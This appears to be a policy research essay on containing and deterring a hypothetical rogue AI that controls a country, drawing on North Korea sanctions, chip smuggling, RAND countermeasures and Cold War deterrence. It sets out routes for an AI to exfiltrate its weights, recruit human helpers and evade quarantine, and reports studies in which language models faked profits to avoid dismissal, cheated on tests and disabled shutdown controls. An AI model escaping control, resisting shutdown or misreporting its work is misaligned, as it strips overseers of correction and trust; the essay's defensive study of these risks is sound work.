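UN sanctions on North Korea go further than CoCom did because they also restrict what the country can sell. The Security Council has banned North Korea's main exports, including coal and textiles, and in 2017 it capped the country's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. Smugglers evade the cap by pumping oil between ships at sea, and Russia has breached it more openly. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated from satellite images that North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels from a Russian port between March and October 2024.

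North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and 9 million artillery shells and rockets in return for fuel and weapons, according to a monitoring report described in Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the independent panel that monitored the sanctions for the UN, according to Global Issues' *DPRK Korea* (2026). Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. The Security Council's sanctions committee on North Korea still had no chair when Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) appeared, because Council members could not agree on how to divide such posts.

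North Korea has brought in money even more easily than oil. The monitoring team counted $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The State Department put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Around 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in a theft the FBI attributed to them within days (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

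TRM Labs, which sells tracing software, estimates in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that the country stole $7.4 billion in 2026. That is more than a fifth of the Bank of Korea's estimate of North Korea's national income in 2025. Most of the money stolen from Binance left in about 20 minutes. The thieves then made thousands of seemingly automated transactions to hide where it came from, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

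The defenders were fast too. TRM Labs reports that cryptocurrency issuers and one blockchain's emergency council froze nearly $2.7 billion. In November, a court allowed the American government to seize over $1.2 billion of the stolen funds (Reddy, 2026, *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft*). But at the end of October the thieves held $2.4 billion in currencies that have no issuer, so nobody could freeze it.

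North Koreans also take remote software jobs abroad under false names. The monitoring team estimates that they typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The team found them working for health-care systems, gambling platforms and animation studios. Some also helped to rob their employers. In 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from the online game Munchables but struggled to move or launder it. 38 North criticises the team for listing many laundering techniques without showing how they connect, which leaves governments unsure where to intervene.

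A rogue AI would be well suited to remote work. If it held 10,000 jobs at once and earned the bottom of that range in each, it would bring in $420 million a year. But human-controlled AI systems would be selling the same kind of work, probably at much lower prices, so theft might pay better.

All this has happened even though North Korea is one of the most isolated countries in the world. It has needed only about a thousand public internet addresses, links to the rest of the internet through China and Russia, and hackers and programmers, many of whom work from abroad.

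### What an enclave would run out of

An enclave's most obvious imports would be chips, spare parts and fuel. If the example country's 1% of the world's compute is roughly 200,000 chips, they might draw 280 megawatts with their servers and cooling, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

If that station burned coal, it would need about 900,000 tonnes a year, too much for a country without mines to smuggle in. A nuclear reactor would need about 7 tonnes of fuel for the same output, and solar panels would need none. Cutting off fuel could therefore put heavy pressure on some enclaves and almost none on others. It would probably hurt the inhabitants before the AI, because the AI would decide who got the remaining electricity.

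Chips wear out, but nobody has published a good measurement of how quickly a large stock shrinks without replacements. The closest evidence is how often failures interrupt training. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 H100 chips, or about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. The same paper cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, which is about the same rate.

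Most interruptions do not permanently disable a chip. Meta attributed a little under 60% of its interruptions to the chips and their memory, or about 10 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Many of those chips would have worked again after a restart or repair, so 10% is probably a high estimate of yearly losses, and 17% is higher than the evidence supports.

| Chips lost per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half the stock gone after |
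|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 17% | 39% | 16% | 3.7 years |

The chips might fail faster as they aged, and the enclave could run short of cheaper parts first, such as power supplies or cooling pumps. But it could strip broken servers for parts.

Failures would reduce the usable stock a little further. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on a large AI system and projected that operators would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to keep working despite them. Failures are a problem mainly because training synchronises many chips, so one fault can stop them all. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers 11 months on two clusters with 24,000 older chips, where jobs ranged from small experiments to very large training runs.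 An enclave could lose less time by running many small jobs, but it might then be unable to train the largest models.

Wear alone would therefore weaken an AI slowly. Even at a loss of 17% a year, the enclave's total computing output would grow if better software doubled the work it got from each chip every two years.

An embargo would matter more for keeping the enclave from adding chips than for letting its existing ones wear out. If the outside world doubled its stock of chips every year while the enclave lost 10% of its own, the outsiders' lead would grow from 99 to 1 to about 5,400 to 1 after five years. Even if none of the enclave's chips wore out, the outsiders' growth alone would bring the lead to about 3,200 to 1.

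### How many chips would get through

To replace 10% of its stock each year, the example country would have to smuggle in 20,000 chips. Eight-chip servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, so the shipments would total about 325 tonnes, or a few dozen shipping containers. At $30,000 a chip, the chips would cost $600 million.

Smugglers have moved more than that to China, which the United States has tried to cut off from the most advanced AI chips since 2022. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export,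 at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

Smuggling into China is an imperfect guide to smuggling into an enclave, because China trades with nearly everyone and a crate of servers can pass as ordinary cargo. Any crate bound for a blockaded country would be suspicious. But the smugglers who supplied China charged what Chinese companies could afford, and an AI with stolen money might pay far more. Even at $120,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion that nobody could freeze after the Binance theft would buy 20,000 chips.

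The containing side could tolerate some smuggling. If it stopped 90% of the chips the enclave ordered, the remaining tenth would hardly change the balance while the stock outside was doubling every year. Some goods got past CoCom's export controls too, and the Soviet Union still fell behind. Large-scale smuggling would also leave traces in sales records and power use.

### One copy abroad

Leaks out are much more serious than leaks in, because one successful attempt to get the AI's weights out would put a second copy of the AI beyond the border. If the border stopped 99.9% of attempts and the AI made 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

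Unlike a state, an AI can copy itself, and its weights fit on a small storage device. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The next table shows how long sending a terabyte would take.

| Link | Speed | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One fast fibre connection | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| A satellite dish | 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
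| A deliberately slowed link | 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| A shortwave radio link | 10 kilobits a second | 25 years |

A person could also carry it across the border on a memory card that weighs less than a gram.

Judging by the table, slowing every link would help, because the AI could not leave quickly without drawing attention. But it might compress its weights, or send a smaller model that shared its aims and could acquire resources for it. It might also send only research results, for somebody outside to use in training a new model.

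AI companies already try to protect their models' weights from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help. Keeping weights inside an enclave could be harder still, because the AI there might want to give them away, whereas companies want to keep theirs. A government that had fallen behind in AI might accept a copy, believing it could control the AI.

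A copy abroad would start with almost nothing, and would need money, several chips with enough memory to hold it, and somebody to rent them from. If chips rented for $3 an hour each, a server of eight would cost about $210,000 a year, a small sum for an AI that could steal. With $2.4 billion it could rent more than 90,000 chips for a year, nearly half the enclave's own stock, if it found enough companies willing to rent to it. This is one reason to control money at the border as well. A copy might do little for a long time if it had no funds, but a rich one could quickly become a second enclave, and it would have no territory to surround.

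Britain's AI Security Institute tests parts of this process by measuring whether models can obtain computing power and money and copy themselves in simulated settings. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two years. It had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have improved considerably since then. In a 2024 analysis for METR, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier to a large population of AI copies running on hidden clusters and earning enough to cover their costs. Their analysis was theoretical, but an AI able to seize a country could presumably run a server abroad.

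The example's most doubtful assumption is that no working copy of the AI runs outside the country. An AI that planned to take over a country would have strong reason to send copies abroad first, while its links were still open and nobody was searching.

### Helpers on the outside

Even a sealed country could get help from people who live elsewhere. North Korea has found such helpers inside the United States by paying them, without any need for brilliant persuasion. The Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. At a laptop farm, helpers keep company laptops running so that workers abroad appear to be in America. The department separately announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian who brokered identities.

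An AI could offer pay, and it could also be persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to a good cause is much easier to justify than helping an AI that has seized a country, so AI's advantage may be smaller when the request is criminal. But if the AI contacted a million people and only one in 10,000 agreed, it would have 100 helpers, some of whom might not know whom they were helping.

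The RAND researchers Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater are less worried. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they argue that persuasion can always fail, and that an AI which relies on it risks detection because someone may report the attempt. They recommend rules that require several people to approve an action, or that split a secret among them so that nobody can reveal it alone.

Rules that require several officials to agree can help a great deal. If an AI has a 1% chance of winning over each of three officials, and their decisions are independent, its chance of winning over all three is one in a million. But their decisions may not be independent, because an argument that convinces one might convince the others, or the AI might threaten all three with the same harm. The rules also protect only a particular system, such as the controls of a power grid, so they would not stop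 a stranger from renting a server for the AI.

### Vermeer's three options

If copies did get out and spread, governments would have few good tools left. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might in theory use quickly, alone and worldwide. It assumes that the AI has spread around the globe or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

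The first option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground that could induce damaging voltages in wires and chips. Vermeer doubts that this would work well enough. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, and nobody could learn the effect on data centres without trying it. One detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of an attack on themselves and fire back. Even if they didn't, the damage to power grids and computers might hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

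The second is to shut down the internet, for which Vermeer considers three methods:

- The largest network companies could withdraw the routing announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The American government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The United States could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are American and the rest are in allied countries. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
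- People could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but would not stop it.

Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm to people, who use it to run hospitals, banks and power grids. At best, a shutdown would keep the AI's copies from spreading and working together. People would still have to find and delete the copies, without the internet to coordinate the search.

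The third option is to release specialised AI tools. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI and erase it. The hunter would have to be strong enough to win and still remain under human control, but Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because the limits that keep it safe could also make it lose. The hunter's great advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power.

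Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, although he considers the specialised tools more promising. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, and stresses that they should prevent one from happening.

### Cutting off one country

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks and cutting power to data centres. These measures would matter most against an enclave, and some of his objections to global action would not apply to them.

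The outsiders would have to disconnect only one country from the internet, and they could do much of this from their own side of the border. Whole countries have lost their connections before, though for other reasons. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down, and almost all of Egypt's networks disappeared from the internet within hours. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and the repair took five weeks. Tonga had some satellite service again within days, so cutting cables alone would not keep a country offline.

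In an enclave the AI would control the internet providers, so the containing side could not give them orders as Egypt's government did. A quarantine would need at least the following:

- Every country at the other end of a cable, by land or sea, disconnects its end.
- Satellite companies refuse to serve any terminal inside the enclave. They can usually tell where a terminal is, but a company from a country outside the coalition might keep serving it.
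- Neighbours remove or jam the mobile-phone masts and radio links within reach of the border.
- Guards search people, ships and parcels for storage devices, and for drones that could carry them.

The weakest point would be a neighbouring country that refused to take part, perhaps because it wanted the AI's research. A single fibre connection through its territory would defeat everyone else's controls in 13 minutes.

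Searches would also conflict with any offer of refuge to the inhabitants. If 100,000 people left the enclave, guards would have to assume that some carried a memory card, perhaps without knowing it. Guards could take away all electronics at the border and give people new devices on the other side, but they could not reliably find a card the size of a fingernail in everyone's luggage, or inside a person. Turning refugees back would close that route but leave them under the AI's control.

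Cutting the links would do less if the AI had already sent copies abroad, but it would still help. The copies could no longer use the enclave's chips or receive much of its research. They would have to find their own money and computing power among companies that were looking for them. Human-controlled AI tools could search those companies' servers with permission, an easier job than the one Vermeer imagined for a hunter/killer AI, which would first have to break in. The enclave could still send instructions to the copies by shortwave radio, so outsiders could not assume that they had stopped cooperating.

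Vermeer's other two options, an electromagnetic pulse and a hunter/killer AI, also change. The example country might be small enough for one warhead detonated in space to cover most of it with a strong pulse. But the weaker field around it would reach neighbouring countries, and the pulse could leave millions of inhabitants without power. When the targets are known, Vermeer prefers cutting power to a data centre or a region. Either method would be an attack on the enclave and would risk retaliation like any other strike. Sending in a hunter/killer AI would also be an attack, and the rogue AI would have the enclave's data centres.

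### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater together make a more hopeful argument. They think reliable safeguards may be possible even against a superintelligence, because it would still have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. Engineers could build defences on those limits, as they already do in computer security, where nobody expects perfection.

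In their example, two people exchange messages while an AI tries to read them. The pair add defences as they assume a more capable AI. They store their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption that resists quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, no amount of intelligence can recover the message, because every possible text of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text. Each step makes the AI use more time or energy and raises the chance that somebody notices it.

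This optimism is compatible with Vermeer's pessimism about a global crisis, because the defenders here design their systems in advance, whereas in Vermeer's scenario the AI has already spread through computers whose owners did not prepare for it.

A one-time pad would protect the outsiders' messages but would not keep the AI's weights inside the enclave. Limited bandwidth would help, since sending the weights out over a shortwave link would take 25 years. The AI is also limited by the fact that chips are physical objects. It can send a design over a cable, but somebody has to build a factory to make the chip.

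*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to the RAND work, agrees that the idea deserves effort, because defences that stopped a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one that obeyed a criminal or a hostile government. But it doubts the proposed safeguards, because human attackers already get past air gaps, shielding and encryption. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iran's centrifuges without an internet connection, probably on a portable drive.

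The reply also objects that upgrading the security of power grids and other vital systems could take years, and an AI that improved quickly would not leave that much time. A quarantine has the same problem. Disconnecting a cable takes minutes once everyone has agreed, but if a coalition began negotiating with cable owners, satellite companies and neighbouring governments only after an AI had seized a country, the first copy of the AI would probably have left long before the negotiations ended.

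## Deterring an AI: what a threat would have to threaten

An AI confined to an enclave could still attack with whatever it already had, such as a pathogen, knowledge of a flaw in a foreign power grid, or copies of itself abroad. Western governments had a similar problem during the Cold War. They could neither remove Soviet missiles nor reliably shoot them down, so they tried to persuade Soviet leaders not to fire. To do that, they had to know something about what those leaders wanted, and people facing a rogue AI might know much less about what it wanted.

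### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing around 1960, distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to destroy something the attacker values, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. American bombers that could burn Soviet cities deterred mainly by punishment, and an army that could hold its ground in West Germany deterred mainly by denial. Snyder noted that forces suited to denial remain useful if deterrence fails, because an army that discourages an invasion can also fight one.

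The economist Thomas Schelling wrote mostly about punishment. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he treated the power to hurt as a kind of bargaining power that works best when held in reserve. To use it this way, a government has to know what its opponent treasures and fears. Schelling also pointed out that every such threat contains a promise not to hurt an opponent who complies, since people who expect to be shot either way have no reason to obey a gunman's order to stand still.

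Punishment therefore deters only under four conditions:

1. The opponent values something that the threat can reach.
2. It understands the threat, including which acts would trigger it.
3. It believes that the other side would carry the threat out.
4. It believes that restraint will spare it.

Denial needs less. The opponent has to care whether its attack works, see that it probably won't, and lose something by trying.

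### Leaders with something to lose

Soviet leaders had cities, a ruling party and their own lives to lose, and American planners disagreed about which mattered most to them. In the late 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter them. Later officials doubted that men who had risen under Stalin put the population first. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to threatening the leaders, their control of the country and their armed forces.

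The threat seems to have frightened Soviet leaders. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general who worked on war plans, told American interviewers after the Cold War about an exercise in 1972. The General Staff briefed Leonid Brezhnev on the likely results of an American first strike, including 80 million Soviet dead. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev's hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether it was only an exercise.

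The other three conditions took deliberate effort. Western troops in Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but Schelling argued that they made the American threat believable because Washington could hardly ignore their deaths. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders sometimes took many hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the next year. Kennedy also gave Moscow reasons to expect that restraint would be safe by promising publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

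Most analysts think the Kim family's first aim is to stay in power, and the American threat targets that aim. The Pentagon said in its 2018 and 2022 reviews of nuclear policy that the regime could not use nuclear weapons and survive. The fourth condition is the weakest in this case. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

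The threat has not prevented smaller attacks either. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. International investigators blamed North Korea, which denied it. The North's leaders presumably knew that nobody was likely to destroy the regime over one ship.

### The dispute over rogue states

Some American officials doubted that threats would work on such regimes. President George W. Bush's national security strategy of 2002 argued that the threat of retaliation was less likely to deter the leaders of "rogue states", because they took more risks and gambled with their people's lives. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt answered that the United States could deter Saddam Hussein, and already had. He had chemical weapons during the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them against American forces or Israel, both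 of which could have retaliated with devastating force.

The evidence from 1991 is mixed, however. President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq in a letter not to use chemical or biological weapons, support terrorism, or destroy Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq held back its chemical weapons but set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Saddam may have judged that the Americans would come to Baghdad for him only if he used chemical weapons. If so, he was rational enough to weigh threats by how believable they were.

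North Korea has been a longer test of whether threats can deter rogue states. In 2017 H. R. McMaster, then the American national security adviser, was still asking how classical deterrence theory applied to such a regime. North Korea had already had nuclear weapons for more than a decade, and it has never used one in war. So far the record favours those who thought deterrence could work, at least against the worst acts.

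But their case rested on visible evidence, since a dictator who has spent decades purging rivals plainly wants to stay alive and in office. Bush said in 2002 that deterrence meant nothing against terrorist networks "with no nation or citizens to defend." That worry applies more directly to an AI, which might rule millions of people without caring whether any of them lived.

### The case that threats would fail

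Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) are researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they write that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs costs and changes course to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives or make decisions in the same way. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force might lose their effect. They conclude that the threat of retaliation could not coerce it.

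This combines two claims. The first is that the AI would not respond even to a threat that could reach it. The Los Alamos paper gives little support for that, and it describes the AI as "self-preserving", which would give the AI a reason to respond. The second is that threats could not reach the AI. That is plausible if the AI has spread around the world, but less so if it depends on a dozen data centres at known addresses in the example country.

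### Why almost any aim gives an AI something to lose

An older argument suggests that outsiders need not know what an AI wants in order to threaten it effectively. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, and Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's version, in which certain instrumental values raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Survival is the clearest example, since an AI cannot pursue a goal if it no longer exists. If this is right, a threat to the AI's computers would also put its goals at risk, whatever they are.

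Thorstad objects to arguments that AI will resist shutdown, on the grounds that an agent may have many goals at once. Survival might serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so nobody can infer how the agent will behave without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. The objection also applies to deterrence, because the threat of shutdown would not deter an AI that does not mind being switched off.

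The objection is weaker against an AI that already holds a country. Such an AI has kept control of power stations and ports against the wishes of everyone outside, which is the same kind of evidence that observers had about dictators. This evidence does not prove that the AI wants to last indefinitely, because it might want the country only until it completes some project.

Even if the AI does want to survive, deterrence requires more than that. The AI has to value what it has enough not to gamble it. Let complete victory be worth 1 to the AI, let its present position be worth *v*, and let destruction be worth 0. Suppose it expects outsiders to leave it alone with probability *h* if it does not attack, and to destroy it if it attacks and fails. Restraint is then worth *hv*, while an attack is worth its chance of success, *s*. The AI attacks if

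*s* > *hv*.

If *v* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.9, it needs a greater than 45% chance of success. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | The AI attacks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 45% |
| It already has 99% of what it wants | 89% |
| It has only 1% of what it wants | 0.9% |
| It thinks outsiders would retaliate only half the time | 29% |
| Copies elsewhere would preserve half the value of its position | 30% |
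| Copies elsewhere would preserve 90% of that value | 8% |
| It sees only a 10% chance that outsiders will leave it alone | 5% |

(If outsiders retaliate with probability *e*, and a failed attack that goes unpunished leaves the AI where it was, the threshold is *ehv* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*hv*). If copies preserve a share *b*, it is *hv*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *bv*).)

The same AI could be very cautious or very reckless depending on *v*, which the argument from survival does not determine. In fact, the argument gives reason to expect a lower *v*. As Goldstein notes, power and resources also help with almost any goal, so an AI that wants to survive for instrumental reasons probably wants the rest of the world's computers for the same reasons. An AI whose aims grew with its resources might regard a single country as worth almost nothing compared with what it could gain.

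Backup copies weaken even a fully believable threat. The AI would lose little if all the enclave's data centres were bombed but a copy abroad could carry on nearly as well. A copy with no money or chips could do much less, so searching for copies and cutting off their funds would also strengthen deterrence.

An AI would also be harder to deter if it could achieve its aims quickly or with few resources. An AI that needed only one small server would lose little if other data centres were destroyed, though it would also have little to gain by conquest. An AI that could achieve its aim through the attack itself would be more dangerous. If it wanted only to kill a particular group of people, retaliation would come too late to matter to it.

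### Threatening language models with shutdown

Researchers have tested how language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave when facing shutdown or replacement. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) put four models in charge of a company's financial reports and told them they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. In the third loss-making year, three reported false profits in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five.

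That looks like a strong wish to survive, but two later experiments found no such effect. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small coding tasks. In each task, one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three cheated in 68% of episodes with no pressure, 67% under a threat of shutdown, and 86% when told they had failed repeatedly.

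In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten models through seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. Some shortcuts involved disabling controls that would shut down a machine or a training run. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Describing the stakes as existential made no real difference. But when the approved procedure could not work, the models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210.

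The lack of an honest alternative may also explain the fake profits. The financial agents could not make the company profitable, so lying was the only way left to keep their position. They had also learned from their instructions that they might not be fully monitored. If the lack of an alternative was a cause, the lesson for an enclave is that a threat can provoke the conduct it is supposed to prevent when it leaves the AI no acceptable way to comply.

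None of these experiments tests deterrence directly, because none threatened a model with destruction for misbehaving. In the first two, the threat gave the model a reason to succeed at the task, and cheating was a way to do that. A better test would offer the same shortcut with and without a believable penalty for taking it, and vary the size of the penalty and the chance of detection separately.

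Asking a model how it would react is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 choices between accepting their own shutdown and harming people to avoid it, and asked for both a public answer and a hidden "inner" one. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its inner ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose harm in its inner answers. But asking for a secret thought encourages a model to invent a character who has one. In Ozer and Nti's study, the model's answers instead understated its misbehavior. GPT-5.6 rejected every shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated on 86% of the coding tasks.

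In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not a probability. They found that no study gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory, and they add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test for the most dangerous traits. Companies also trained all these models to be obedient, whereas an AI that had seized a country would have departed from that training in some unknown way.

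### Would it understand the threat?

An AI trained on human writing would have read a great deal about deterrence. Generous and colleagues regard this as a danger because developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it. They compare this to handing an enemy one's war plans. But an AI with this training is at least unlikely to misunderstand the basic idea of deterrence. In 35% of the episodes in which Ozer and Nti's agents cheated, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

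The AI would find it harder than Soviet and American leaders did to know which acts would bring which punishment. Those leaders could threaten each other's cities, and both sides understood the threat. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own. An enclave contains both, but bombing its inhabitants would punish them rather than the AI. Goldstein suggests adapting the "price list" that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, so that it matches each human city to a cluster of the AI's computers.

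If the example country's data centres were equal in size, the AI would lose a twelfth of its computing power for attacking one foreign city. A graded list of penalties like this is more believable than a threat to destroy everything over one blackout, and it leaves the AI something to lose after the first exchange. But an AI that cared little about one data centre might accept the loss. Outsiders would have to set the penalties without knowing how much the AI valued the computers.

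### Would it believe the threat?

The AI would have reason to doubt the threat. To protect the inhabitants, the outsiders would already have held back from attacking, and the AI might expect them to hold back again. It might also expect to attack without being identified. Generous and colleagues note that satellites and forensic methods make it hard to hide who launched a nuclear attack, whereas a cyberattack or a slow-acting pathogen might be untraceable. That could protect even an enclave under constant suspicion, because a coalition only 60% sure who had released a disease might never agree to bomb anyone.

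The closest experiments on belief are simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 threats or other moves at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In the few cases where deterrence succeeded, the threatening side had already shown that it would act. A reputation for keeping one's word was not enough to deter opponents. In open-ended games, they trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it.

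The rules probably account for part of this. Territory moved toward whichever side chose the more aggressive action, and a side that gained enough of it won outright. Escalating was therefore often good play, and a model lost nothing real if the simulated world was destroyed. Payne also had the models play characters loosely based on Cold War leaders, including one described in the prompt as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The games show that models can reason about threats and still ignore them when the rewards favour escalation, but not how an AI would act if its own computers were at stake.

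A much larger study suggests such choices are also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of those were threats. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the prompt assigned them to North Korea, which suggests they were partly reproducing what people have written about that country.

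An AI able to hold a country would presumably be more consistent. If it were not, and it reconsidered every day, a threat that deterred it in 99 decisions out of 100 would still fail before long.

### Would it expect restraint to save it?

Payne's most useful result for an enclave is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, where waiting could mean certain defeat. On a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000, the median of its highest moves was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios. Still, theory predicts this pattern for a player who has nothing to lose by attacking.

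A rogue AI might see itself in that position from the start. If it expected outsiders to delete or retrain it as soon as they could, *h* would be close to zero, and even a poor chance of success would be worth taking. Retraining might seem as bad to it as deletion, because the retrained system would no longer pursue its old aims. A state that surrenders can keep its people and its language, but the AI might not be able to surrender and keep anything comparable.

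Visible preparations to destroy the enclave would make the punishment more certain, but they would also make the AI less cautious. Outsiders could pair the threat with offers of lasting safety, but the AI would have to believe both.

### Denial asks less about what the AI wants

Deterrence by punishment requires estimates of *v*, *h* and the value of any copies, all of which depend on the AI's aims and beliefs. Denial lowers *s*, the chance of success, which depends mostly on the AI's methods and the outsiders' defences. Vaccines prepared in advance would reduce the harm from a pathogen whether or not the AI that released it feared retaliation.

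Detection belongs with denial, because many attacks work only if nobody notices them in time. Criminologists have found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. There is weak evidence of the same pattern in AI. When Ozer and Nti told the models that a human auditor would review every change to their files, GPT-5.6 cheated in 75% of episodes instead of 97%. Kimi K3, which they added later, cheated in 26 of 60 episodes instead of 57. But DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed, Gemini cheated every time, and the effect across the five models in the original plan was not statistically significant.

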